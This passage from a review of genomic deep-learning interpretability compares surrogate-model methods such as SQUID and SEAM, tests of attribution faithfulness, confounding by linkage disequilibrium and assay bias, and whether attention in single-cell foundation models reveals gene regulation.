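In DFIM, one backward pass covers every possible partner of the changed feature, but Jabeen and Ben-Hur (2026), in *A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions*, still describe the method as computationally demanding. They use a faster method, SATORI, which looks for pairs of filters with unusually high attention between them but works only on networks with a suitable attention layer. Attention weights are never negative, so on their own they can suggest that two motifs interact but can't show whether the motifs reinforce or replace each other.

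For DNA language models, the Categorical Jacobian measures how changing one letter alters the model's predictions of the letters at all other positions. It takes about as much computation as ISM, but it detects dependencies between letters, which may be unrelated to gene activity.

### Fitting a simpler model around one sequence

A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a network for sequences similar to the one of interest. Researchers can then interpret the surrogate's weights instead of the network's. Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models*, introduced a method called SQUID, which works in three steps:

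1. Make 100,000 copies of the sequence, changing each letter with a probability of 10 percent.
2. Run the network on every copy.
3. Fit a surrogate to the predictions.

The randomly mutated copies carry many different combinations of mutations. If a sequence has two binding sites of seven letters each, about 23 percent of the copies keep both intact, 50 percent have mutations in just one, and 27 percent have mutations in both. The surrogate can therefore learn how losing both sites affects the network's prediction, which ISM never tests.

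The surrogate first calculates a hidden score φ, then passes it through a fitted curve g to get the prediction, g(φ). In the pairwise version,

φ = θ₀ + Σ θᵢxᵢ + Σ θᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

The θᵢ are the effects of single letters, and the θᵢⱼ are interactions between letters at two positions. The additive version leaves out the last sum.

The curve matters because a network's predictions often level off. For one sequence, adding the curve to an additive surrogate raised the squared correlation between its predictions and the network's from 0.58 to 0.86. The curve also changes what counts as an interaction, because the pairwise terms then describe only what the curve can't explain. A curve that flattens at 1 can reproduce the "either" rule from two additive effects, and one that stays at 0 until both sites are present can reproduce the "both" rule.

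Seitz and colleagues used the pairwise version on a network that predicts chromatin accessibility, studying 50 sequences with two nearby binding sites for the transcription factor AP-1. On average, losing both sites lowered the prediction by more than the sum of the drops from losing each one alone, so the sites were partly redundant, as in the "either" rule. In one sequence with three AP-1 sites, some pairs interacted positively and others negatively. When the team removed the curve from the surrogate, all the pairs appeared to interact positively and about equally strongly, because the pairwise terms made up for the missing curve.

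SQUID can also use random backgrounds. With BPNet, the team inserted Nanog and Sox2 sites 0 to 32 letters apart and found that the strength of their interaction rose and fell with each turn of the DNA helix.

SQUID's main disadvantage is the amount of computation it requires. It needs 100,000 predictions for each sequence, so its developers recommend it for studying particular sequences in detail rather than scanning a whole genome. The pairwise version also becomes impractical beyond about 100 letters, because the number of weights grows from roughly 80,000 at that length to about 8 million at 1,000 letters.

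*Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning* describes SEAM, a later method from the same team. Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues again make 100,000 mutated copies of one sequence, but instead of fitting a formula, they calculate an attribution map for each copy and cluster the maps. All the copies line up with the original, so each cluster preserves the full arrangement of motifs, which TF-MoDISco's seqlets do not. Comparing the predicted activity of clusters that have lost different sites shows how the sites interact.

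SEAM can also find mutations that create new sites. In a fruit fly enhancer, changing a single letter turned an activating AP-1 site into a site for a repressor called TTK, and the predicted activity fell sharply.

| Method | What it can recover | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| TF-MoDISco | Motifs, but not their spacing, order or cooperation | Attributions for every sequence, then clustering |
| Global importance analysis | Spacing, order and cooperation, in arrangements that researchers choose to test | About 1,000 predictions per arrangement |
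| DFIM | Cooperation between pairs, as arranged in one sequence | One backward pass per changed feature |
| SQUID, pairwise | Cooperation between pairs, near one sequence or at chosen distances in random DNA | 100,000 predictions per sequence, up to about 100 letters |
| SEAM | Cooperation between sites in one sequence, and new sites created by mutations | 100,000 attribution maps per sequence |

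## Do attribution scores faithfully report what a model has learned?

Attribution scores are faithful if they match how the model uses its input, even if the model hasn't learned correct biology. For example, if a network recognises active DNA only by its share of Gs and Cs, faithful scores attribute its predictions to Gs and Cs rather than to motifs.

Nobody knows the correct scores for a network, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They plant motifs in artificial sequences and check whether the motifs get high scores, change nucleotides and check whether the predictions change as the scores imply, or retrain the network and check whether the scores stay the same.

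### Planted motifs

In the simplest test, researchers insert a known motif into random DNA, train a network to recognise sequences that contain it, and see whether its letters get the highest scores. Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022), in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, argue that this is too easy, because motifs in real DNA tend to occur in combinations and at preferred positions. They built a harder test from regions of accessible DNA in five human cell lines:

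1. Find the motifs in each 400-letter region.
2. Shuffle the region to destroy any other patterns, then put the motifs back where they were.
3. Make negative examples from regions that are accessible only in other cell types. Keep their motifs in place too, but take the background letters from shuffled positive examples, so that both groups have the same mix of letters.

Both groups of sequences contain motifs, so a network has to learn which combinations and positions matter. The study compared 19 versions of the attribution methods by how well they ranked motif letters above the other letters.

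DeepLIFT tended to do best and ISM second best. A variant of GradCAM, an image-recognition method, did poorly, although it had done well in an earlier test with one planted motif. GradCAM gives each filter a single weight for the whole sequence, so it misses effects that depend on position or context.

Integrated gradients sometimes did worse than multiplying the gradient by the input, the method they were meant to improve on, probably because most points on the path from the reference to the input are not real DNA sequences. When Prakash and colleagues followed the model's prediction along this path, the prediction sometimes moved away from its final value before reaching it.

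They also scored a k-mer support vector machine with a method designed for such models. The resulting scores were about as good at finding motifs as the best scores from the weaker of their two networks.

A network may not learn every motif planted in the data. These networks had AUCs of only 0.77 to 0.85, and a motif that a network ignores should get a low score. Prakash and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why ISM came second. Another is that changing one letter may not disrupt a motif enough to affect the prediction.

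### Equally accurate networks with different maps

In *Towards Trustworthy Explanations with Gradient-Based Attribution Methods*, Labelson, Tripathy and Koo (2021) trained networks on synthetic regulatory DNA using various methods for limiting overfitting. Networks that were more accurate on new sequences did not necessarily produce better saliency maps. However, they found no clear trade-off between accuracy and map quality, and well-tuned conventional methods could achieve both.

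Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues (2022) measured the differences on a larger scale in *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*. They trained 390 networks to recognise 200-letter sequences containing at least three motifs from a set of five, and kept the 327 networks with an AUC above 0.97. For each network, they divided the average score at the planted motifs by the average of the ten highest scores elsewhere. A ratio below 1 means the strongest false signals score higher, on average, than the true ones.

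The table gives averages for some of the set-ups. "Standard" units turn negative values into zero, while "exponential" units raise e to the power of their input. Batch normalisation rescales values inside the network to keep them in a similar range during training.

| Training | First layer | Batch normalisation | AUC | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard | No | 0.974 | 0.78 |
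| Ordinary | Exponential | No | 0.976 | 1.72 |
| Ordinary | Exponential | Yes | 0.974 | 2.45 |
| Noise added to inputs | Standard | No | 0.982 | 0.94 |
| Noise added to inputs | Exponential | Yes | 0.981 | 2.98 |
| Adversarial | Standard | No | 0.973 | 0.47 |

The first and third rows have the same AUC, but the ratio is three times as high in the third, so accuracy alone cannot identify which network has the clearer map.

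Majdandzic and colleagues suggest that benign overfitting causes messy saliency maps. Even if the fitted noise doesn't make predictions less accurate, it still affects the slope at each letter. A messy saliency map may therefore accurately show messy slopes, in which case a better attribution method won't fix it but different training might.

Exponential units in the first layer helped in all 13 comparisons where nothing else changed. Training methods meant to smooth a network's response gave mixed results. A penalty on steep responses doubled the ratio to 1.57 for the ordinary network in the first row, but lowered it in both set-ups with batch normalisation. Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to mislead the network, lowered the ratio in both reported set-ups.

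With real DNA, nobody knows where all the true signals are, so the ratio can't be calculated. Majdandzic and colleagues propose choosing networks by how consistent their maps are across sequences, because real motifs, unlike noise, should recur. One measure of consistency counts the six-letter strings in the highest-scoring tenth of positions and compares their frequencies with those in the full sequences. The other averages the scores of neighbouring positions and measures how tightly the resulting patterns cluster.

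The second measure followed the signal-to-noise ratio better, but not in every set-up. In the published averages, the two correlate at about 0.64 among set-ups with exponential units and only about 0.1 among those with standard units. Majdandzic and colleagues warn that a network that has learned a few motifs well can look more consistent than one that has learned many. Consistency is therefore useful for rejecting networks with very noisy maps, but weak evidence that a particular map is faithful.

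On real accessibility data, too, the most accurate of 26 networks did not have the most consistent attribution maps. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.686 with the measurements, and its maps had a consistency of 0.257, while a network with a correlation of 0.596 had a consistency of 0.529.

### Correcting the gradient

Part of the noise in a saliency map comes from one-hot encoding, which represents each DNA position as four numbers that always add up to 1, even after a mutation. The network also accepts inputs with other totals, but its training data include none, so its gradient in the direction that changes the total is arbitrary. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026), a review, describes the result as spurious components that look like noise in attribution maps.

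The remedy follows from the arithmetic of a mutation. Let g_A, g_C, g_G and g_T be the slopes for the four letters at one position. The gradient predicts that changing A to C will change the output by g_C − g_A. Adding the same amount to all four slopes leaves this difference unchanged, so the part that the slopes share says nothing about any mutation. Subtracting their mean removes it:

corrected g_A = g_A − (g_A + g_C + g_G + g_T)/4

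The four corrected slopes add up to zero. The corrected slope for the letter present is three quarters of the average drop the gradient predicts for the three possible mutations.

Suppose two positions both contain an A. At the first, the slopes are 0.9 for A and 0.7 for each of the other letters. At the second, they are 0.3 for A and −0.1 for each of the others. The uncorrected scores are 0.9 and 0.3, which makes the first position look three times as important. But the predicted drop from a mutation is 0.2 at the first position and 0.4 at the second. The corrected scores, 0.15 and 0.30, correctly rank the second position higher.

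The correction takes almost no computing. ISM doesn't need it, because it only compares real sequences. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT don't need it either if the reference is a shuffled sequence and the scores at each position are added up, because the shared part then cancels out. It doesn't cancel if the reference is all zeros, which may be one reason shuffled references did better than zeros in the tests by Prakash and colleagues. But shuffled references also did better than average letter frequencies, which add up to 1 and so cancel the shared part too.

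Even a corrected gradient measures only the local slope of the model's response, so it can misestimate the effect of replacing one nucleotide with another if that response is curved. It also still contains any noise from overfitting.

### Mutations that reverse a prediction

A mutation test checks attribution scores against the model's own behaviour. In *Utilizing Mutations to Evaluate Interpretability of Neural Networks on Genomic Data*, Ozbulak, Kang and colleagues (2022) studied a network that predicts whether a cell will start making a protein at a given point in a sequence. They made every possible single-letter change at 200 positions in each of 1,195 sequences that the network had correctly classified as start sites, producing 717,000 mutants. The prediction switched to "no" for 18,682 of them.

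They then applied seven attribution methods to each of these mutants and checked whether the highest-scoring letter was in the same codon (group of three letters) as the mutation. Near the start site, they accepted any letter in a short stretch known to affect that site. Many of the mutations created a stop codon, which ends the protein early.

| Method | All mutations | New stop codons | Other mutations after the start site |
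|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 45.1% | 97.9% | 3.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 44.3% | 96.5% | 3.6% |
| Guided backpropagation | 42.0% | 96.6% | 1.0% |
| DeepLIFT | 41.9% | 96.7% | 2.3% |
| Gradient SHAP | 36.4% | 78.1% | 3.0% |
| Deconvolution | 27.8% | 60.2% | 1.9% |
| Kernel SHAP | 7.0% | 11.4% | 2.5% |

(Layer-wise relevance propagation passes credit backwards through the layers, much as DeepLIFT does. Gradient SHAP approximates Shapley values with averaged gradients.)

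The best methods almost always found a new stop codon, wherever it was. For the other mutations after the start site, all seven methods did little better than picking a nucleotide at random, which would land in the right codon about 1.5 percent of the time.

The test is strict, however, because a mutation can reverse the answer by lowering a prediction from 0.51 to 0.49, even if other letters contribute far more to the result. A low attribution score for that mutation would then be faithful. In this network, a stop codon probably outweighs all other evidence.

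A fairer test is whether changing high-scoring letters affects the prediction more than changing other letters. Khodagholi and Yousefi (2026), in *Validating Interpretability in siRNA Efficacy Prediction*, propose this test for models that predict how well siRNAs, short RNAs that silence genes, will work. Researchers use saliency maps, which score each letter, to decide which letters of an siRNA to edit. When Khodagholi and Yousefi moved models from one dataset to another, they sometimes found "inverted saliency", in which editing the top-scoring letters changed the prediction less than editing random ones. In other cases, the scores were faithful but the predictions were wrong. Saliency maps therefore need to be tested again on each new dataset, even if they passed on an earlier one.

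### Retrained copies of one network

Training usually starts from random weights, so two copies of a network can be equally accurate but rely on different features. This is especially likely when features are strongly correlated, as variants in linkage disequilibrium are. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, with such correlation, no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once.

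Suppose one copy of the model relies more on variant 1 and another relies more on variant 2. A faithful ranking has to put variant 1 first for one copy and variant 2 first for the other, so it isn't stable. A stable ranking, which keeps the same order for both copies, is wrong about one of them. A ranking can avoid both problems only by leaving the two variants tied, which makes it incomplete.

For boosted decision trees, the paper derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the scores of two such features, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, one feature's score is 5.3 times the other's. The ratio is infinite for the lasso, which keeps one feature and drops the other, so this kind of instability isn't specific to deep learning.

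Averaging attribution scores over several retrained copies of a network helps. The average of the copies' gradients is the gradient of their average prediction, and the same is true of ISM and integrated gradients. The averaged scores are therefore faithful to the group of networks, provided that the researcher also uses the group to make predictions. If each copy's false signals are independent, averaging ten copies reduces them to about a third. But averaging can't remove an error that all the copies share, and the averaged scores may not describe any single copy well.

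### Current large models

The older findings largely hold for recent models, although some of the tests are flawed. Zhou and colleagues adapted three pretrained DNA models (DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3) to predict the binding of five transcription factors, then applied five attribution methods to the models. The methods ranked positions very differently. The average rank correlation between any two methods was at most 0.373, and between integrated gradients and the Categorical Jacobian it was −0.021.

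These figures exaggerate the disagreement, because most positions in a sequence matter little and their ranking is mostly noise. For each method's 20 highest-scoring positions, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients had an average overlap of 0.494 (the number of shared positions divided by the number that either method chose). This corresponds to sharing about 13 of the 20, compared with about one for two random sets. Zhou and colleagues instead take it to mean that the methods agree on fewer than half of the important positions.

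They also ran deletion tests, masking letters in order of their scores and measuring how fast the prediction fell. Integrated gradients did best for most of the transcription factors, though no method was consistently good. For the factors SP1 and TBP, masking the top positions hardly lowered the predictions, whichever method ranked them.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, fine-tuned their own versions of two of these models and found that a deletion test can fail for reasons unrelated to the scores. The test assumes that a fully masked sequence has a low prediction. For the factor CTCF, such a sequence scored 0.596, so the model still classified it as a binding site. The average prediction for CTCF fell from 0.676 to 0.555 after 32 letters were masked, then rose to 0.767 after 128. In DNABERT-2, masking also changes how the model divides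 a sequence into tokens, its units of input. Masking 300 letters of a 512-letter sequence quadrupled the number of tokens, so a change in the prediction may reflect the new format as well as the lost information.

For the other four factors, a fully masked sequence scored 0.03 to 0.20, so the test was usable. Masking in the order given by integrated gradients lowered the predictions by 1.0 to 2.3 standard deviations more than random masking did. This is good evidence that the scores carry information about these models.

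SP1 and TBP are among those four, even though the highest scores for them almost never fell on the known motif. The models seem to have hardly used the motif. A uniformly random sequence scored 0.983 for TBP, while real binding sites averaged 0.745. A simple k-mer classifier also came within 0.1 of the full model's AUC for both factors, compared with a gap of 0.32 for CTCF. If so, the models learned a shortcut, and attribution scores that peak outside the motif reflect this faithfully. Accuracy was above 0.9 for all five factors, so it did not reveal the problem.

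### What can't completeness guarantee?

Integrated gradients and Shapley values are considered reliable because they have provable properties. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that two of these properties, completeness and linearity, do not make the scores informative about what happens when a feature changes. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference prediction. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. The theorem applies to every method that has both properties.

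Suppose two models each use a single feature, with a value of 0 in the reference and 1 in the real data. As the feature increases from 0 to 1, model A's prediction rises steadily from 0 to 1, while model B's rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. Completeness requires the feature's score to equal the overall change in the prediction, so the score is 1 in both models. But if these trends continue, raising the feature slightly above its real value would raise model A's prediction and lower model B's.

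Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any score and any two kinds of behaviour near the real data, as long as the models can be moderately complex, as neural networks can. A researcher might use a rule based on the score to tell rising models from falling ones. If the rule is right at least 90 percent of the time for every rising model, it is right at most 10 percent of the time for some falling models, so in the worst case no rule does better than guessing. The same applies to deciding whether a prediction depends on a feature at all.

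The proof assumes continuous features, such as expression levels. Bilodeau and colleagues say that it extends to features with more than a few possible values, so it may not cover the four letters of DNA. But the same problem does occur in DNA. In the example with two binding sites, integrated gradients and Shapley values gave each site 0.5 whether removing it would lower the prediction by 1 or not at all.

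A worst-case result also doesn't show how attribution methods perform on typical networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, none of them genomic. Integrated gradients and Shapley values performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on images. The deletion and stop codon tests show that integrated gradients can do far better than guessing on trained DNA networks. But the theorem shows that completeness doesn't guarantee this, so researchers need such a test for each model and question.

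### Testing the model directly

The theorem doesn't apply to a researcher who changes the input and reruns the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs it takes to detect whether a prediction depends on a feature, if the prediction can't change faster than the feature does. When one feature varies by up to 5 percent, testing five random values gives a better than 90 percent chance of detecting a 1 percent change in the prediction, with no false alarms. For ten features that may act together, the same test takes about 20,000 runs, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

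DNA makes direct testing easier because each position has only three alternatives. In silico mutagenesis (ISM) can therefore compute exactly how any single mutation changes the model's prediction, and a researcher can test all of the roughly one million versions of a ten-letter stretch. Longer stretches have too many combinations of mutations to test in full, so attribution scores are still useful for choosing which ones to try.

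Direct tests can also show what a model relies on, without attribution scores. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (2026) tested DNA language models on designed promoters, keeping the motifs fixed while raising the share of As and Ts in the surrounding DNA from 30 to 80 percent. The models assigned higher probabilities to sequences with more As and Ts, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. In a separate test of whether they preferred motifs in their correct positions, the models scored between 0.40 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Simpler models based on the physics of protein binding did well on the position test.

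## Does what a model has learned show how genes are regulated?

Attribution scores can be faithful to a model and still mislead a biologist, because a model can predict well from inputs that don't affect the outcome. Suppose variant A makes people taller, and variant B has no effect on height but is in strong linkage disequilibrium with A. A ridge regression might give each variant about half the weight. Changing B in the model's input then changes the prediction, so a high score for B is faithful to the model, but editing B in an embryo would not change the person's height.

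Relatedness can mislead in a similar way if a model predicts a trait by recognising families. The laboratory assay can also mislead, because a model can learn the patterns it leaves in the data.

### Do crop networks learn the effects of markers?

Ubbens, Parkin and colleagues (2021), in *Deep neural networks for genomic prediction do not estimate marker effects*, tested whether networks need to know which alleles a plant has at its markers (the variants that breeders measure). They trained a network without showing it any genotypes:

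1. Take a training plant and a second plant whose trait the network has to predict.
2. Compare the two plants at every marker. Write 1 if their genotypes match exactly and 0 if they don't.
3. Give the network this row of 1s and 0s, along with the training plant's trait value.
4. To predict the trait of a new plant, repeat this with every training plant and average the results.

The network reduced each row of matches to a single number before combining it with the trait value, so it could learn little more than how similar two plants are, perhaps with some markers counting more than others.

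Ubbens and colleagues compared a network without genotypes with DeepGS, a convolutional network that had full access to them. They also tested two other networks and two linear models, GBLUP and the lasso. The four datasets covered lentils, wheat and an oilseed crop, with 230 to 2,536 plants and 17,000 to 39,000 markers each. All six methods were about equally accurate, except that the lasso was slightly worse on two datasets. The network without genotypes was not significantly worse than DeepGS on any dataset.

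Some researchers conclude that networks for crop prediction rely mainly on overall relatedness. They call this shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy cue, much as an image network might recognise cows by the grass around them.

The evidence is better for the larger datasets. Splitting the 230 lentil plants into five folds leaves only 46 in each test set, so a correlation measured on one has a standard error of up to 0.15. With 2,403 wheat plants, the standard error is below 0.05.

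The paper's title also claims more than the test shows, because DeepGS might use the genotypes without gaining accuracy from them. Relatedness and marker effects are not fully separate, since GBLUP predicts from overall similarity but is equivalent to a ridge regression with a small weight on every marker. Still, a high attribution for one marker may only mean that the marker helps to identify a high-yielding family.

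Classical methods share this weakness. *Improved genomic prediction performance with ensembles of diverse models* compared classical and machine-learning models on crop data. Many pairs of models made similar predictions, but only a few pairs agreed on the genetic markers' effects.

### Attributions for human height

Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, measured how well attributions find variants associated with height. They trained networks with three hidden layers on more than half a million variants from about 300,000 UK Biobank participants. They excluded close relatives, which limits the family shortcut, and adjusted height for age and sex.

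They tested gradient saliency, Gradient SHAP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting scores. For each variant, they then averaged the size of the score over about 33,000 held-out people. They used three measures:

- **Recall:** They added 400 artificial variants with known links to height and counted how many were among the highest-scoring variants. There were 100 each of four kinds: additive, dominant (one copy has the same effect as two), recessive (only two copies have an effect) and epistatic (in 50 pairs).
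- **Precision:** They gave every real variant a decoy by shuffling its genotypes between people. If irrelevant real variants reach the top as often as decoys do, precision is 1 minus the ratio of decoys to real variants there.
- **Stability:** They trained ten networks and measured how much each variant's score varied between them.

The table gives recall and precision for the top 1 percent of scores. Gradient SHAP and DeepLIFT were within about 0.01 of integrated gradients throughout. The last row is a genome-wide association study (GWAS), which here fits a separate linear regression to each variant.

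| Method | Additive | Dominant | Recessive | Epistatic | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| GWAS | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |

Precision fell quickly further down the ranking. In the top 10 percent, it was 0.51 for saliency and 0.37 for integrated gradients without SmoothGrad. Scores were moderately stable across the ten networks. The standard deviation of a typical variant's score was 38 percent of its mean for saliency and 46 percent for integrated gradients.

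The networks found about 20 percent of the epistatic variants, compared with the 1 percent expected by chance. This is good evidence that networks can learn interactions and that attributions can reveal them. But the comparison with GWAS is unfair, because a regression on one variant at a time can't detect a pair of variants that have no separate effects. For the recessive variants, a regression with separate terms for one and two copies would have been a fairer comparison.

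The artificial variants were also easy to find. The weakest had a target correlation with height of 0.018, which is about nine standard errors from zero with this many people, and none had neighbours in LD that could be mistaken for them. Reynolds and Pan acknowledge that their artificial variants may not capture LD and that their decoys don't reproduce all the correlations in real genomes.

This matters most for precision. A variant that doesn't affect height but lies next to one that does is still correlated with height, while its decoy isn't, so the variant counts as a correct result. So does a variant that is only more common in a taller part of Britain, because the study didn't adjust for ancestry. The figure of 0.92 is therefore an estimate of the share of top variants that are associated with height, and the share that affect height could be far lower.

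### What does fine-mapping add?

Among variants in strong LD, the lasso's selection is unstable. Statistical fine-mapping instead gives each candidate variant a posterior inclusion probability (PIP), the probability that it affects the trait.

The simplest version assumes that exactly one variant in a region has an effect. It calculates how well each candidate would explain the data if it were the cause, then divides by the total for all candidates. If a variant's association with the trait is z standard errors from zero, its share is roughly proportional to exp(z²/2). Two candidates with z values of 6.0 and 5.8 would get PIPs of about 0.76 and 0.24. If they were in perfect LD, their z values would be identical and each would get 0.5, however large the study.

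Fine-mapping's probabilities reflect the uncertainty better than one large weight and one zero, but they depend on assumptions. If the study didn't measure the causal variant, fine-mapping assigns the probability to its neighbours instead, just as a network can use a combination of those neighbours as a proxy for it. Fine-mapping also can't show what a variant does in the cell.

Sequence-to-function models can supply that missing part. Most of them train on a single reference genome, so LD between people's variants can't confound their predictions. *ChromBPNet* (Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues, 2025) describes a convolutional network that predicts chromatin accessibility from 2,114 letters of DNA, and uses it to score nearly 12 million variants in K562 leukaemia cells. For three red blood cell traits, variants with large predicted effects were up to 70 times more common than expected among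 those with a PIP of at least 0.4.

One variant had a PIP of 1 for the average volume of red blood cells. The attributions showed that it disrupts a site where GATA1 and TAL1, two proteins essential for making these cells, bind together. The two kinds of evidence are largely independent, so their agreement makes this explanation much more credible than either would alone.

### Learning the habits of an enzyme

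Some of the patterns a sequence model learns can come from the assay rather than from gene regulation. ChromBPNet is trained on data from ATAC-seq, which uses the enzyme Tn5 to cut accessible DNA and records where the cuts occur. Tn5 cuts some sequences more readily than others, so the data reflect this bias as well as accessibility.

Pampari and colleagues first trained a network, without any correction, to predict the total number of cuts in a region and how they were distributed along it. Attributions for the total highlighted the motifs of well-known transcription factors. Attributions for the distribution also highlighted many letters outside any known motif, and TF-MoDISco grouped these into patterns that closely resembled Tn5's preferences. The scores were probably faithful, because the enzyme does affect where the cuts fall. But a biologist could easily have mistaken the patterns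 for the motifs of undiscovered transcription factors.

ChromBPNet separates the two influences as follows:

1. Train a small network on inaccessible DNA, where few transcription factors bind and the pattern of cuts mostly reflects the enzyme.
2. Freeze the small network's weights.
3. Train a larger network on accessible and background DNA, combining its predictions with those of the small one. *DNA-aware evaluation and debiasing of sequence-to-function models* explains that the two networks' scores for each position are summed before the model turns them into probabilities. The larger network then has little reason to learn the enzyme's preferences.
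4. Remove the small network, and use only the larger one for predictions and attributions.

To test this, Pampari and colleagues inserted the GATA1 motif into random sequences and predicted the cuts in GM12878, a line of immune cells. The uncorrected model predicted a footprint, a dip in cuts where a bound protein would shield the DNA. But these cells don't make GATA proteins, so nothing could have been bound there. The footprint disappeared after the correction.

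They also compared ATAC-seq with DNase-seq, an assay that uses a different enzyme. The average distance between the two models' predicted distributions, where 0 means identical, was 0.58 without the correction and 0.26 with it. This suggests that most of the disagreement came from the enzymes.

The correction depends on choosing the background DNA well. If it includes weakly accessible regions, the small network may learn real motifs, which step 4 would discard. Pampari and colleagues therefore recommend checking which motifs the small network has learned. Training the small network on purified DNA, without the proteins that normally package it, removed only part of the bias.

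### Does attention reveal regulatory networks?

Some researchers hope that single-cell foundation models have learned which transcription factors control which genes. In a transformer such as scGPT or Geneformer, each gene in a cell has an attention weight for every other gene. Researchers average these weights over many cells and treat a high average as a sign of regulation. The 2026 review *Advancing bioinformatics with language models* describes both models as using attention matrices in this way.

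*Central Dogma Transformer II* (2026) is typical of the evidence. It ranked 2,361 genes by their attention from GFI1B, a transcription factor involved in blood formation, and separately by measured effect size. The two top-100 lists shared 28 genes, when about four would be expected by chance. But a model that had learned only which genes respond to most perturbations would also do better than chance.

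Kendiukhov (2026) tested this alternative in *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*. The task was to predict which genes change expression after a researcher silences a given gene. The table shows the AUC of several scores in two cell lines. "Variance" is how much a gene's expression varies, which contains no information about which gene was silenced. The three gene properties are variance, average expression and how often the assay fails to detect the gene.

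| Score | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Co-expression with the silenced gene | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Geneformer's attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Variance alone | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three gene properties | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Three gene properties plus attention | 0.895 | 0.942 |

Attention did better than co-expression in RPE1 cells, but adding it to the three properties did not improve prediction in either cell line. The method could have detected an improvement, since adding pairwise scores raised the AUC by at least 0.45 in simulated data with planted regulatory links.

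Kendiukhov also switched off some of Geneformer's 324 attention heads, the parallel units that calculate attention in each layer. Switching off the 50 heads that best matched known regulatory links had no significant effect on the AUC, while switching off 20 random heads lowered it slightly, from 0.704 to 0.697.

Attention may still contain regulatory information. Changes are easier to detect in variable, highly expressed genes, and a cell may compensate for the loss of a real regulator. When Kendiukhov compared attention with TRRUST, a catalogue of published links between transcription factors and their targets, one late layer of Geneformer reached an AUC of 0.75. Controlling for co-expression removed only 3 percent of this signal. However, in a separate analysis of K562 cells that controlled for general expression properties, attention lost 76 percent of its above-chance signal, while co-expression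 lost 9 percent.

Other parts of these models may contain more information about gene regulation. *Residual-stream geometry of single-cell foundation models carries incremental gene-regulatory signal across tissues* (2026) reports that the models' internal representations add some.

The best classical comparison is GENIE3, which uses regression to find the genes that best predict each gene's expression. Kalfon, Samaran and colleagues (2025), in *scPRINT*, compared it with attention from scGPT, Geneformer and their own model, scPRINT, which they designed for inferring networks and pretrained on 50 million cells. The winner depended on what counted as a correct link:

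- Against links collected mainly from the literature, scPRINT recovered 67 percent more than GENIE3, and scGPT 42 percent more.
- Against links in stem cells supported by both protein binding and perturbation data, scPRINT did best. scGPT and Geneformer sometimes did worse than guessing.
- Against the effects of silencing thousands of genes in K562 cells, GENIE3 did best and scPRINT came second.

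scPRINT overtook GENIE3 on the last test only when Kalfon and colleagues chose its attention heads using part of the correct answers, which GENIE3 didn't receive. Heads chosen to match the literature didn't help there. The three sets of links overlapped very little, so success on one says little about the others.

A foundation model may not be needed to find such associations. Researchers had used TranscriptFormer, another single-cell model, to generate artificial cells and count which genes appeared together with each transcription factor. Souza and Mehta (2026), in *Parameter-free representations outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks*, did a similar calculation on ordinary normalised expression data and also found plausible associations. They checked these against STRING, a database of protein interactions, so their result doesn't establish that either approach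 finds regulation.

Csendes and colleagues found that Gene Ontology features generally grouped genes from the same pathway or regulatory network better than scGPT's gene embeddings did. Similarity between two genes' embeddings also can't show which gene controls the other, because it is the same in both directions.

### What can experiments confirm?

A reporter assay tests whether a stretch of DNA can drive expression by placing it next to a gene whose activity is easy to detect. Genome editing changes the sequence in its normal place, so it also tests whether the change matters there. Silencing a transcription factor tests whether the protein is involved, though some genes that respond may be indirect targets.

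Pampari and colleagues report a prediction that a reporter assay confirmed. A patient with a severe, undiagnosed developmental disorder had a new mutation far from any gene. ChromBPNet, trained on neurons from fetal brains, predicted that the mutation would reduce accessibility by 40 percent. The attributions linked this reduction to a new binding site for NR2F1, a protein that represses genes. The team tested the enhancer with and without the mutation in mouse embryos. The mutation eliminated the enhancer's activity in the forebrain, hindbrain and eyes, and reduced it in the midbrain. A nearby mutation that ChromBPNet had predicted to be harmless had no effect.

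The experiment strongly supports the predicted loss of activity. It supports the role of NR2F1 less directly, because the team didn't test whether the effect disappears without that protein. It also doesn't prove that the mutation caused the patient's disorder. More generally, Pampari and colleagues cite experiments in which editing motifs in human cells with CRISPR had effects that agreed well with ChromBPNet's predictions.

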